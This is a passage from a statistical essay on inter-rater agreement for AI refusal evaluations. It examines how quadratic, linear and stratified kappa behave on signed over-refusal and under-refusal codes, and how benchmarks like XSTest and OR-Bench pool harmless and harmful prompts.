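As a increases, κ(a) puts more weight on R, so from pass/fail to quadratic kappa it only rises if R is greater than V and only falls if R is smaller. Warrens proves this for three-category tables and observes that κ(a) almost always rises on ordinal scales. It rises in all four of his examples from the medical and psychiatric literature. The only published table he found where it falls is in Cohen's original 1960 paper.

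Kappa often rises from unweighted to linear to quadratic weighting because raters seldom confuse the two ends of a scale. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Unweighted kappa was 0.53, linear 0.63 and quadratic 0.74.

Warrens suggests stricter benchmarks for quadratic kappa, since it usually gives higher values. No fixed adjustment of this kind will work on a two-sided scale, because quadratic kappa is higher than pass/fail kappa for Judge Y and lower for Judge X.

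One of Warrens's medical examples shows how large the upward difference can be in real data. It contains 1,734 paired results from a test for human papillomavirus, classified as negative, low positive or high positive. Quadratic kappa is 0.83, but the kappa for distinguishing the middle category from the other two is 0.42. For a laboratory, this means low positives are hard to classify consistently. If the same counts came from a refusal rubric, where the middle category is the only pass, 0.42 would be the pass/fail kappa, and a report that gave only quadratic kappa would omit it.

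The downward difference can come from very few responses. In the earlier table of signed codes, two opposite-error pairs among 100 responses were enough to make R −3.2. Although R had only about 10% of the weight in quadratic kappa, it lowered the value to 0.10, from a pass/fail kappa of 0.44.

If the raters had agreed on those two responses, one as an over-refusal and one as an under-refusal, their totals would be unchanged and quadratic kappa would be 0.50, while pass/fail kappa would still be 0.44. When failures are rare, quadratic kappa may depend mainly on a few responses that the raters marked as opposite errors, and an evaluator should read those responses before drawing conclusions about the judge.

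### Quadratic kappa can ignore shared passes

Another problem is that quadratic kappa can be unaffected by how many responses both raters call appropriate, the middle category. In *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, Warrens (2012) proves that this happens on scales with an odd number of categories when one rater uses mirror-image categories equally often. On the signed coding, that rater gives as many −1s as +1s and as many −2s as +2s.

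The signed codes allow a short proof. Let x be one rater's code for a response and y the other rater's. The quadratic disagreement weight is

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

Averaging over all the responses gives the observed disagreement. For the expected disagreement, the two codes are independent, so the average of xy is the average of x times the average of y:

Do = mean(x²) + mean(y²) − 2·mean(xy)

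De = mean(x²) + mean(y²) − 2·mean(x)·mean(y)

If the first rater uses mirror-image codes equally often, mean(x) is zero and the last term of De disappears. Substituting into κ = 1 − Do/De and multiplying through by the number of responses leaves

κ = 2·Σxy / (Σx² + Σy²)

A response that both raters code 0 adds nothing to any of these sums, so adding or removing such responses cannot change the result.

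The proof needs only one rater's codes to average zero, which is slightly weaker than Warrens's condition when there are five categories. In this case, with three categories, the Σxy in quadratic kappa's numerator is the number of responses to which both raters assign the same error, minus the number to which they assign opposite errors. The denominator is the number of responses that one rater fails plus the number that the other fails.

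For example, suppose two raters agree on 10 over-refusals and 10 under-refusals. On another 20 responses, one rater reports an error and the other calls the response appropriate, with five responses in each of the four possible cells. The raters never report opposite errors on the same response. The table below keeps these counts fixed and adds responses that both raters call appropriate.

| Both "appropriate" | Total responses | Same code | Pass/fail kappa | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
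|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 50% | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 60 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 100 | 80% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 160 | 200 | 90% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the raters never agree that a response is appropriate, since each passes ten responses that the other fails. Their verdicts match less often than chance predicts, yet quadratic kappa is 0.67, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". Kappa is still 0.67 in the bottom row, where they agree on 160 passes, because the formula gives 2 × 20 / (30 + 30) in every row.

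The effect can matter even without exact symmetry. In the earlier table with two opposite-error pairs, each rater gave six −1s and four +1s. Removing all 85 shared passes from that table would lower quadratic kappa only from 0.10 to 0.08 but would lower pass/fail kappa from 0.44 to −0.50.

The effect weakens as the failures become more one-sided. If over-refusals are the only failures either rater reports, the raters use just two categories, and quadratic kappa equals pass/fail kappa. The same judge's quadratic kappa could therefore respond to shared passes when the judge rates a model that only over-refuses, but barely respond to them when the judge rates a model that errs equally in both directions.

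Warrens's second result explains the zero for Judge X. Quadratic kappa is zero if one rater's codes have the same distribution over the responses the other rater coded −1 as over those the other rater coded +1. Each product from one group then cancels a product from the other, so Σxy in the formula is zero. Judge X gets every verdict right, but its kappa is still zero because it splits its codes 10, 0 and 10 in both groups.

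Warrens gives an example with two tables of 30 items each. The raters agree on three items in the first table and on 20 in the second, mostly in the middle category. Unweighted kappa is −0.25 for the first and 0.32 for the second, but quadratic kappa is zero for both. Li (2016), in *A Note on the Linearly and Quadratically Weighted Kappa Coefficients*, derives this insensitivity more concisely by splitting the table of weights into simpler parts.

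### The link to the intraclass correlation

Quadratic weights have a theoretical justification as well as an intuitive one. In 1973 Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed that quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and random error.

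The formulas for Do and De above are enough to show the connection. Their difference, De − Do, is twice the covariance of the two raters' codes, which measures how far the codes rise and fall together. De can be rewritten as the sum of the two raters' variances plus the squared difference between their averages. Therefore

κ = 2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

This is the intraclass correlation for two raters who both rate every item, apart from a correction that shrinks as the sample grows. The squared term penalises a judge that is consistently more lenient or stricter than the reference labels. If the two raters' scores have the same average and variance, the result is the Pearson correlation.

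The formula also explains why adding shared passes can leave weighted kappa unchanged. With no shared passes in the example above, each rater's codes have a variance of 0.75, and their covariance is 0.50. With 160 shared passes, the variance is 0.15 and the covariance is 0.10. Both are a fifth of their earlier values, so their ratio is still 0.67.

Warrens calls this behaviour paradoxical and says it shows that quadratic kappa fails as a measure of agreement. It is less surprising in a measure of reliability, which describes how well raters tell items apart. Two raters who both place a response at the centre of the scale have shown little about how well they can separate permissive responses from restrictive ones. An analyst might reasonably accept this behaviour on a scale of disease severity.

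On a two-sided scale, scores vary with how permissive the responses are, not how good they are. The variance is greatest when a set is split evenly between severe over-refusals and severe under-refusals, even though all the responses are equally bad, and it is zero when every response is perfect. Raters can therefore reach a high quadratic kappa by telling over-refusals from under-refusals, even if they often disagree about which responses failed. Mixing harmless and harmful prompts can inflate kappa for a similar reason.

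With five codes, severe errors also have a disproportionate influence. A response that both raters code −2 adds 4 to Σxy, as much as four responses that both code −1. A response coded −2 by one rater and +2 by the other subtracts 4, enough to cancel either contribution.

### Linear weights as an alternative

Warrens recommends linear kappa whenever a single index has to summarise agreement on an ordinal scale. His main evidence is that it responds to agreement on the middle category. In one of his examples, three tables differ only in how many items both raters put in the middle category (0, 21 or 71). Linear kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, while quadratic kappa stays at 0.50.

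Linear kappa can also be interpreted through the cuts that divide an ordered scale in two. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) builds on a proof by Vanbelle and Albert (2009) that uses these cuts. A five-point scale has four possible cuts, one between each pair of neighbouring points. Two ratings that are three steps apart have three cuts between them, and this count gives the linear weight.

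Linear kappa is an average of the ordinary kappas calculated at each cut, each weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at that cut.

On the codes −1, 0 and +1, there are two cuts. One separates over-refusals from everything else, and the other separates under-refusals from everything else. Applied to the earlier table with two opposite-error pairs, they give these values:

| Question at the cut | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
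|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is it an over-refusal? | 0.08 | 0.113 | 0.29 |
| Is it an under-refusal? | 0.06 | 0.077 | 0.22 |
| Both cuts added together (linear kappa) | 0.14 | 0.190 | 0.26 |

Evaluators do ask both of these questions, so linear kappa is easier to justify than quadratic kappa on a refusal rubric. But both cuts put the two errors on opposite sides, so neither separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. This is why Judges X and Y can have the same linear kappa even though one gets every verdict right and the other gets 40 wrong. In the table of shared passes, linear kappa is 0.47 even when the raters agree on no passes.

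An average can also hide poor agreement at one point on the scale. Warrens reanalyses a study in which two pathologists classified 118 tissue slides on five grades, from negative to invasive cancer. Linear kappa was 0.65, but the kappas at the four cuts were 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. On a refusal rubric, the separate kappas could show that a judge recognises over-refusals well and under-refusals badly.

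Warrens's advice is therefore right about the choice between linear and quadratic kappa for an evaluator who cares mainly about verdicts. Linear kappa reduces the opposite-error ratio from 4 to 2, but not to zero. Warrens was also writing about scales on which categories other than the middle one can be correct. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) notes that the main reasons for both sets of weights are theoretical, and that both can behave badly on some data.

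### When opposite ratings are the worst disagreement

Distance weights do suit some uses of a refusal rubric, such as correcting a model. Judge X has a pass/fail kappa of 1 and finds all 40 failures, but it gives the wrong direction for 20 of them. If it calls an over-refusal an under-refusal, a developer who relies on that label will make an overcautious model even more cautious. Judge Y misses 20 failures, which leaves those faults uncorrected but doesn't make them worse.

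Sometimes the way the ratings are used determines the weights. Suppose a developer can adjust how permissive a model is, and moves the setting one step for each step in the judge's code. If the reference code is x and the judge gives y, the setting ends up |x − y| steps from where it should be. Linear weights fit if the harm is proportional to that error. Quadratic weights fit if the harm is proportional to its square, so that a two-step error does four times as much harm as a one-step error.

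Distance weights also fit when a researcher wants to measure permissiveness itself. For example, a researcher might compare the average signed codes of two versions of a model to see whether the newer one has drifted towards giving more help than requests call for. Zero is then one position among several, and a judge that puts a response at +1 when it belongs at −1 has made a larger error than one that puts it at 0. The intraclass correlation is a natural measure here, and it usefully penalises a judge that is consistently too lenient.

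A third case is looking for raters who apply opposite policies. Pass/fail kappa would not detect the conflict over the locked phone, for example, because it counts the rater who imagined an owner and the one who imagined a thief as agreeing. A low quadratic kappa alongside a high pass/fail kappa suggests this kind of conflict. For Judge X, the conflict is directly visible in the counts, which include 20 opposite-error pairs when eight would be expected by chance.

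None of this applies to an evaluation that publishes only the share of acceptable responses. Judge X would pass the same 60 responses as the reference labels, for a pass rate of 60%. Judge Y would report the same rate, but only because it passes 20 bad responses and fails 20 good ones.

*Beyond Training* committed to quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, so the choice could not depend on which weights gave the best result. That precaution is just as useful for a refusal rubric, provided the team using it first decides how it will use the ratings. If the team chose quadratic weights in advance only because the scale is ordered, it would be committed to treating an over-refusal mistaken for an under-refusal as four times as bad as a failure mistaken for a pass.

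## Refusal tests that mix harmful and harmless prompts

A refusal test can detect both kinds of error only if it includes prompts that a model should answer and prompts that it should refuse. On harmful prompts alone, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Test designers therefore usually label each prompt harmless or harmful before any model responds to it. The labels make responses easier to score, but they also tell raters in advance which error is possible on each prompt. An agreement coefficient calculated over harmless and harmful prompts together can therefore overstate how much raters agree about the responses, because some of the agreement comes from the labels.

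### How designers build the tests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of the first tests of over-refusal, contains 250 prompts that are clearly safe but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The prompts cover ten types, with 25 for each, including figures of speech, historical events and questions about fictional characters. The researchers made small edits to these prompts to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by replacing the process with a person.

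Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing and checking of prompts for *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic requests and rewrote each one into five milder versions. Three other models then voted on whether each version was safe. This produced 80,000 borderline but supposedly harmless prompts in ten categories. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of these that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

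The three models' votes were fairly accurate, but judged against expert labels, they passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate the effect for a batch of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them toxic. The vote would admit 864 safe prompts and 16 toxic ones, so 1.8% of the admitted prompts would be toxic. At that rate, the full set would contain about 1,450 harmful prompts, more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. The true number should be lower, because fewer than 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic to begin with. However, selecting prompts that models refused tends to concentrate the remaining harmful ones in the hard subset, where correctly refusing them counts as over-refusal.

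*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models fulfil 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Because it has no harmless prompts, it can reveal only under-refusal.

Some newer tests have more than two classes of prompt. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task is the same within each set, but the target protein is benign, borderline or dual-use, meaning that work on it could serve research or a weapon. Public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms determine each protein's tier. The test also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

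### What raters record

Under most of these rubrics, raters record what the response did, and the prompt class determines whether that was right. XSTest classifies responses as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A response that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it is a partial refusal.

Several papers use similar rubrics. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of six languages, uses the categories refusal, compliance and "unusable". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its human annotator four options: complied, partial, refused and unsure.

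| Rubric | Labels | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 3 | two human annotations per response | kappa 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | GPT-4o and humans | kappa 0.79 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | small models trained as judges, and humans | kappa about 0.81 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 3 | two humans, 100 responses | kappa 1.00 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | 3 | two LLM judges, 7,200 responses | kappa 0.88 |
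| *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* | 4, merged to 2 | two judges' consensus and one human | 91% raw agreement |

These figures are not directly comparable. The last row, for example, comes from responses that the researchers chose because a judge was likely to get them wrong, and it leaves out 11 of the 100 responses because the two judges disagreed on them.

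None of the coefficients in the table uses distance weights. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, the most common reliability statistic is Fleiss' kappa, an unweighted coefficient for several raters. Weidener and colleagues are an exception because they calculate Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances between the levels of a "compliance ladder", on which three LLM judges place each response.

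None of these rubrics puts over-refusal and under-refusal on one scale. An evaluator who wants a signed code has to combine the response label with the prompt class. With three codes, the conversion is as follows:

| Response | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full compliance | 0 | +1 |
| Partial compliance | −1 | 0 or +1 |
| Full refusal | −1 | 0 |

Partial compliance with a harmful prompt is an error only if the response includes help the model should have withheld. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they compared often hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts. A count of outright refusals would miss this behavior.

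A simpler conversion marks each response as right or wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page does this for a sample of 150 benign and 150 toxic prompts, giving 1 for answering a benign prompt or refusing a toxic one. A model that refuses all 300 prompts and one that answers all 300 would both average 0.5. Cui and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by plotting the refusal rates for benign and toxic prompts on separate axes.

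### Why pooling raises weighted kappa

The conversion table has only one possible error in each column. Two raters who accept that a prompt is harmless must both code the response 0 or −1, and two who accept that it is harmful must both code it 0 or +1. An exception is a response that volunteers harmful detail the user didn't ask for. Otherwise, the raters can't report opposite errors, so their agreement on direction comes from the prompt class, not from how they read the response.

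Suppose half the prompts are labeled harmless and half harmful. Two raters accept these labels but ignore the responses, and each independently fails any response with probability p. Within each class, the raters agree only by chance, so kappa is zero.

Calculating the pooled coefficients starts with the observed disagreements between raters. The observed share of rater pairs that split between pass and fail is d1 = 2p(1−p), and the observed share with opposite errors is d2 = 0.

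The chance terms depend on each rater's overall rates. Across both classes, a rater gives −1 to p/2 of the responses, +1 to another p/2, and 0 to the remaining 1−p. The expected share of pass-against-fail pairs is therefore e1 = 2p(1−p), which equals d1. The expected share of opposite errors is e2 = 2 × (p/2) × (p/2) = p²/2.

With opposite-error ratio a, weighted kappa is

κ(a) = 1 − 2p(1−p) / (2p(1−p) + a·p²/2)

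which simplifies to

κ(a) = a·p / (4(1−p) + a·p)

Setting a to 1, 2 and 4 gives p/(4−3p) for unweighted kappa, p/(2−p) for linear kappa and simply p for quadratic kappa.

| Probability of failing a response | Pass/fail | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

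Two raters who each fail 80% of responses at random would have a quadratic kappa of 0.80. The chance term in kappa includes opposite errors on 32% of the responses, but the raters never report any. This is because at least one of them would have to call help with a harmless request an under-refusal, or refusal of a harmful request an over-refusal.

The inflation remains when the raters do read the responses. If their pass/fail kappa is k within each class and everything else is as before, pooled quadratic kappa is

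k + p·(1 − k)

With k = 0.40, this gives 0.46 if they fail 10% of the responses and 0.70 if they fail half. Pooling therefore matters most for difficult tests and poor raters. Failure rates can be very high on prompts chosen for difficulty. The 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested refused between 3% and 99.8% of the hard subset. Those models are now old, but any test built from prompts that models tend to refuse can have the same problem.

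### Pass/fail kappa can rise too

Pass/fail kappa is zero in that example only because both classes have the same failure rate. If the rates differ, knowing the class helps a rater guess the verdict. The next table again assumes equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts and two raters who agree only by chance within each class.

| Failure rate, harmless prompts | Failure rate, harmful prompts | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Pooled pass/fail kappa |
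|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

In the last row, both raters fail nearly everything in one class and pass nearly everything in the other, so their verdicts usually match even though neither has read a response.

Unequal rates of over-refusal and under-refusal are probably common. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. A cautious model will tend to have many over-refusals and few under-refusals, and a permissive model the reverse.

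This can also happen within one prompt class. The models in SORRY-Bench fulfilled about 9% to 11% of requests in the most refused categories, such as harassment and child-related crimes, but most models answered requests for legal advice. A judge could get some agreement with humans just by recognising the topic. Pooling responses from several models has a similar effect if some models fail much more often than others.

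*GANDR* (2026), a study of legal question answering, measured agreement between its judge and human annotators on 120 answers from six systems. Quadratic kappa was 0.845 over all the answers. The researchers also calculated kappa for each system, to confirm that no single system was responsible for the pooled value. For the simplest system, kappa was 0.76, though with only 20 answers per system, the difference could be sampling error. The same check on a refusal test would need no ratings beyond those already collected.

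### Judges are less reliable on unsafe compliance

Pooling also hides any difference in how well raters recognise the two errors. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two LLM judges in a study of how models respond when part of a harmful request is in Chinese or Spanish. For every response, each judge answered separately whether it refused and whether it gave useful help with the harmful request, so a response could get a yes to both.

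In the pilot, the judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about unsafe compliance.

| Pilot responses from | Kappa, refusal | Kappa, unsafe compliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Changing the judge raised Gemini's unsafe-compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. The first judge marked 152 of the 2,376 responses as unsafe. The second agreed on 147 of those and marked another 266. The two judges seem to have required different amounts of useful detail before marking a response as unsafe, because only five responses were unsafe according to the first judge alone.

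In the main experiment, however, kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.88 on both models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pilot's DeepSeek value was low partly because so few responses were unsafe, about 1% compared with 4.4% in the main run. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini, for which the first judge's rate was almost the same in both runs. The second judge marked far fewer extra responses in the main run, 45 compared with 266, possibly because the pilot judges read at most 4,000 characters of each response, while the later ones read all of it.

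A human audit gives better evidence of a gap. Two people labelled 185 responses to harmful prompts without seeing the judges' labels, and the researchers settled the few disagreements.

| Comparison on harmful prompts | Kappa, refusal | Kappa, unsafe compliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| One human and the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| First judge and the human labels | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Second judge and the human labels | 0.95 | 0.76 |

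The humans agreed equally well on both questions, so unsafe compliance isn't necessarily harder to define. One judge called six responses unsafe that the humans did not, and the other called seven. Each judge also missed one response that the humans called unsafe. Only 15 responses in the audit were unsafe, and the confidence intervals for the two questions overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

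The audit included no harmless prompts, so it gives no reliability figure for over-refusal. To judge over-refusal, a rater must both recognise a refusal and decide whether a partial answer was good enough. In XSTest, people found partial refusals in 21.6% of the responses that Llama 2, with its original instructions, gave to safe prompts, while GPT-4 as judge found them in 5.6%. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which tests whether refusals suit the user's psychological needs, reports high agreement between judges and people on whether a response refuses and lower agreement on whether it is relevant.

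A judge with one consistent bias will make opposite errors on safe and unsafe prompts. On the same Llama 2 responses, GPT-4 labeled responses as compliant too often. It labeled 36% of the responses to safe prompts as full or partial refusals, compared with 59.6% for people. It also labeled 15% of the responses to unsafe prompts as full compliance, while people labeled none that way. In signed codes, it reported too few over-refusals and too many under-refusals.

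The judges in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* had the opposite tendency. In seven of their eight disagreements with the human annotator, they recorded a refusal where the human recorded compliance. This bias would inflate the over-refusal rate and hide under-refusals.

The overall failure rate may not reveal either bias. Suppose the reference labels fail 20% of responses to harmless prompts and 10% of responses to harmful ones, while a judge fails 5% and 25%. If the test has equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, the overall failure rate is 15% for both.

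### Calculating kappa within each class

The simplest remedy is to calculate agreement separately for harmless and harmful prompts. With three signed codes, each class uses only two, so pass/fail, unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa are identical. With five codes, each class has its own severity scale (0, −1 and −2 for harmless prompts, and 0, +1 and +2 for harmful ones), so distance weights are suitable.

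If a project needs one number, it can combine the two classes into a stratified kappa. Let w be the share of all responses that belong to a class, and let Do and De be the observed and expected disagreement within that class. Then

κ = 1 − Σ w·Do / Σ w·De

where each sum runs over the two classes. The observed disagreement is the same as in the pooled coefficient. The expected disagreement now compares raters with people who guess at random but know the class of every prompt, so raters get no credit for knowing it themselves.

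In the following invented example, there are 100 responses of each class, and both raters have the same failure rate within a class.

| | Failed by each rater | Failed by both | Split | Do | De | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless prompts | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Harmful prompts | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Stratified | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
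| Pooled, pass/fail | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.375 | 0.57 |
| Pooled, quadratic | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.455 | 0.65 |

Pooled quadratic kappa is higher than kappa in either class. Stratified kappa lies between the two class values, but closer to the value for harmless prompts, because its formula weights each class by expected disagreement as well as size. Expected disagreement is higher in the class with more failures.

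An evaluator who considers both errors equally important can instead use a plain average of the two kappas, which is 0.46. Weighting by precision, which gives more weight to the class with the smaller sampling error, makes sense if the true kappa is the same in both classes, but that is doubtful given the gap between refusal and unsafe-compliance labels. When the two kappas are as far apart as they are here, any average hides the main finding that the raters are worse at recognising under-refusals.

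XSTest's published figures can be used to estimate how much pooling matters. Röttger and colleagues calculated kappa over all 450 prompts for each of five model set-ups. They also published the share of each label among safe and unsafe prompts, which is enough to estimate chance agreement within each class. These shares also reproduce the published kappas to two decimal places. The middle column below shows what two raters would have scored if they had known only the prompt class and labelled responses at random at the published rates.

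| Model set-up (2023) | Published kappa | Kappa from knowing only the class | Stratified kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Agreement was good in every case, so pooling did not hide poor agreement, but it did change how the set-ups ranked. GPT-4 has the highest published value, although its stratified value is well below those of two other set-ups. GPT-4 answered nearly all the safe prompts and refused nearly all the unsafe ones, so a rater could usually predict the label from the prompt. When labels describe what the response did, pooling therefore inflates agreement most for a model that makes few errors. The derivation showed the opposite for signed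 codes, where pooling is most misleading when errors are frequent.

Separate coefficients are less useful when one class contains hardly any failures. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly all the harmful prompts. One judge marked five of its 2,691 responses as unsafe and the other marked 19, but they agreed on only one of these. Raw agreement was 99.2%, while kappa was 0.08. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists that test as saturated, meaning that models now score too well for it to distinguish between them, which leaves few failures for judges to disagree about.

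If a test produces too few failures for a useful kappa, an evaluator can add responses that are likely to fail by using harder prompts or weaker models, but the resulting kappa will describe the enriched sample, not the original one. Otherwise it is better to report the counts and say that there are too few failures.

### When raters dispute the class

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees on whether a prompt is harmful or harmless, but for some prompts that depends on policy. SORRY-Bench includes legal advice among its potentially unsafe topics, and Xie and colleagues let users drop any category they consider permissible. They also note that GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics that earlier versions had refused, in line with rules OpenAI published in May 2024. The same response could be an under-refusal under one policy and correct under another.

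A refusal in RefusalBench's dual-use tier isn't clearly right or wrong until the evaluator decides what the model should have done. The tier records the organism's official status, and Weidener and colleagues describe the benchmark's main prompts as legitimate research requests. Weidener and colleagues also settle three-way ties among judges by choosing the most restrictive label, which can create over-refusals on benign prompts and hide under-refusals on prompts that a model should refuse.

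Raters who disagree about a prompt's class don't always give codes with opposite signs. Suppose two raters agree that a response fully refuses a request, but one thinks the request is harmless and the other thinks it is harmful. Under the conversion table, the first codes the response −1 and the second codes it 0. If the response fully complies, the codes are 0 and +1. In both cases, one rater passes the response and the other fails it. Only a partial answer, like the one about the locked phone, can lead to codes of −1 and +1.

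A count of opposite errors will therefore miss most disputes about whether a prompt is harmful. If two raters disagreed about this for ten prompts in a hundred, those disagreements could produce all ten split decisions in the first pass/fail table, where kappa was 0.44, even if the raters described every response identically.

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, evaluators can ask each rater to judge both whether the model should answer the prompt and how much help the response gives. Raters should judge the prompt first, before they see the response, so that a refusal doesn't make the request look more suspicious. Evaluators can then calculate one kappa for the prompt class and another for the help given, and derive the signed codes from the two judgements.

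If the ratings already exist, it helps to check whether the disagreements come from a few prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers checked 320 of a judge's labels in each Indian language. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 except in Telugu, where it was 0.56, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements. Those labels record only what the response did, so the disagreements may not be about the prompts' class. Reading four prompts is a much quicker way to find the cause than retraining a judge.

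Prompts that remain in dispute should form a third group with their own results. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* treats disputed-harm prompts as a separate group when it samples responses for human checking. OR-Bench's majority vote does not distinguish prompts that all three models called safe from more doubtful ones that two called safe and one called toxic. Separating the doubtful prompts could supply the third group with little extra work.

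*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an unsigned post from the research group tairc, recommends writing down the expected response to each prompt before testing and keeping a record of reviewers' disagreements. It also notes that some prompts call for a limited answer or a clarifying question rather than a full answer or a refusal. Responses to those prompts can err toward either over-refusal or under-refusal, so raters who agree on the direction of an error are agreeing about the response itself.

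## Setting disagreement weights by the cost of each confusion

Weighted kappa does not require distance weights. Cohen introduced it in 1968 for nominal scales, whose categories have no order, and the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "scaled disagreement or partial credit". *Large sample standard errors of kappa and weighted kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) also describes it as a coefficient for nominal scales. Unordered categories have no distances between them, so the analyst has to judge how serious each confusion is and set the weights accordingly.

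Suppose two raters sort user requests into legal advice, medical advice and weapons, so that each request reaches the right team of reviewers. The legal and medical teams can forward misrouted requests to each other in a minute, but a weapons request sent to either team may sit unread for a day. The analyst might give a weight of 1 to confusing legal with medical advice and a weight of 10 to confusing either with weapons. Distance weights are the special case in which the harm from a confusion grows with the number of steps between the categories.

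Only the ratios between the weights affect kappa. A practical way to find these ratios is to ask the people who will use the ratings how many confusions of one kind they would accept to avoid one of another. *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* points out that the reporting guidelines for agreement studies recommend kappa-type coefficients for ordered scales but give no advice on choosing the weights.

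### A matrix that puts the verdict first

Suppose an evaluation's main result is the share of acceptable responses, although the team will also make some use of severity and direction. The weight for each pair of ratings can then be a sum of three parts:

- the difference in severity between the two ratings
- 2 more if the verdicts differ
- 1 more if the raters report opposite errors

A disagreement between −1 and 0 has a weight of 3, with 1 for the one-point difference in severity and 2 for the different verdicts. A disagreement between −2 and +2 has a weight of 1, because the severities and verdicts match and only the direction of the error differs. The full matrix follows.

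| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **−2** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **−1** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **+1** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **+2** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The largest weights are in the middle row and column, where one rater passes the response and the other fails it. These pairs have weights of at least 3, while pairs of failing ratings have weights of at most 2. The surcharge for a different verdict is 2 to keep these ranges separate. If it were 1, confusing a mild over-refusal with an acceptable response would have a weight of 2, the same as confusing a severe over-refusal with a mild under-refusal.

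Quadratic weights put the largest values in the corners instead. The next table lists each of the ten pairs of different codes once, since the weight is the same whichever rater gave which code.

| Pair of ratings | Verdict-first weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| −2 and −1, or +1 and +2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and 0, or 0 and +1 | 3 | 1 |
| −2 and 0, or 0 and +2 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 and +1 | 1 | 4 |
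| −2 and +1, or −1 and +2 | 2 | 9 |
| −2 and +2 | 1 | 16 |

With quadratic weights, a response that one rater scores −2 and the other scores +2 counts as much as 16 responses that one rater passes and the other marks as a mild failure. With verdict-first weights, it counts a third as much as a single response split between a pass and a mild failure.

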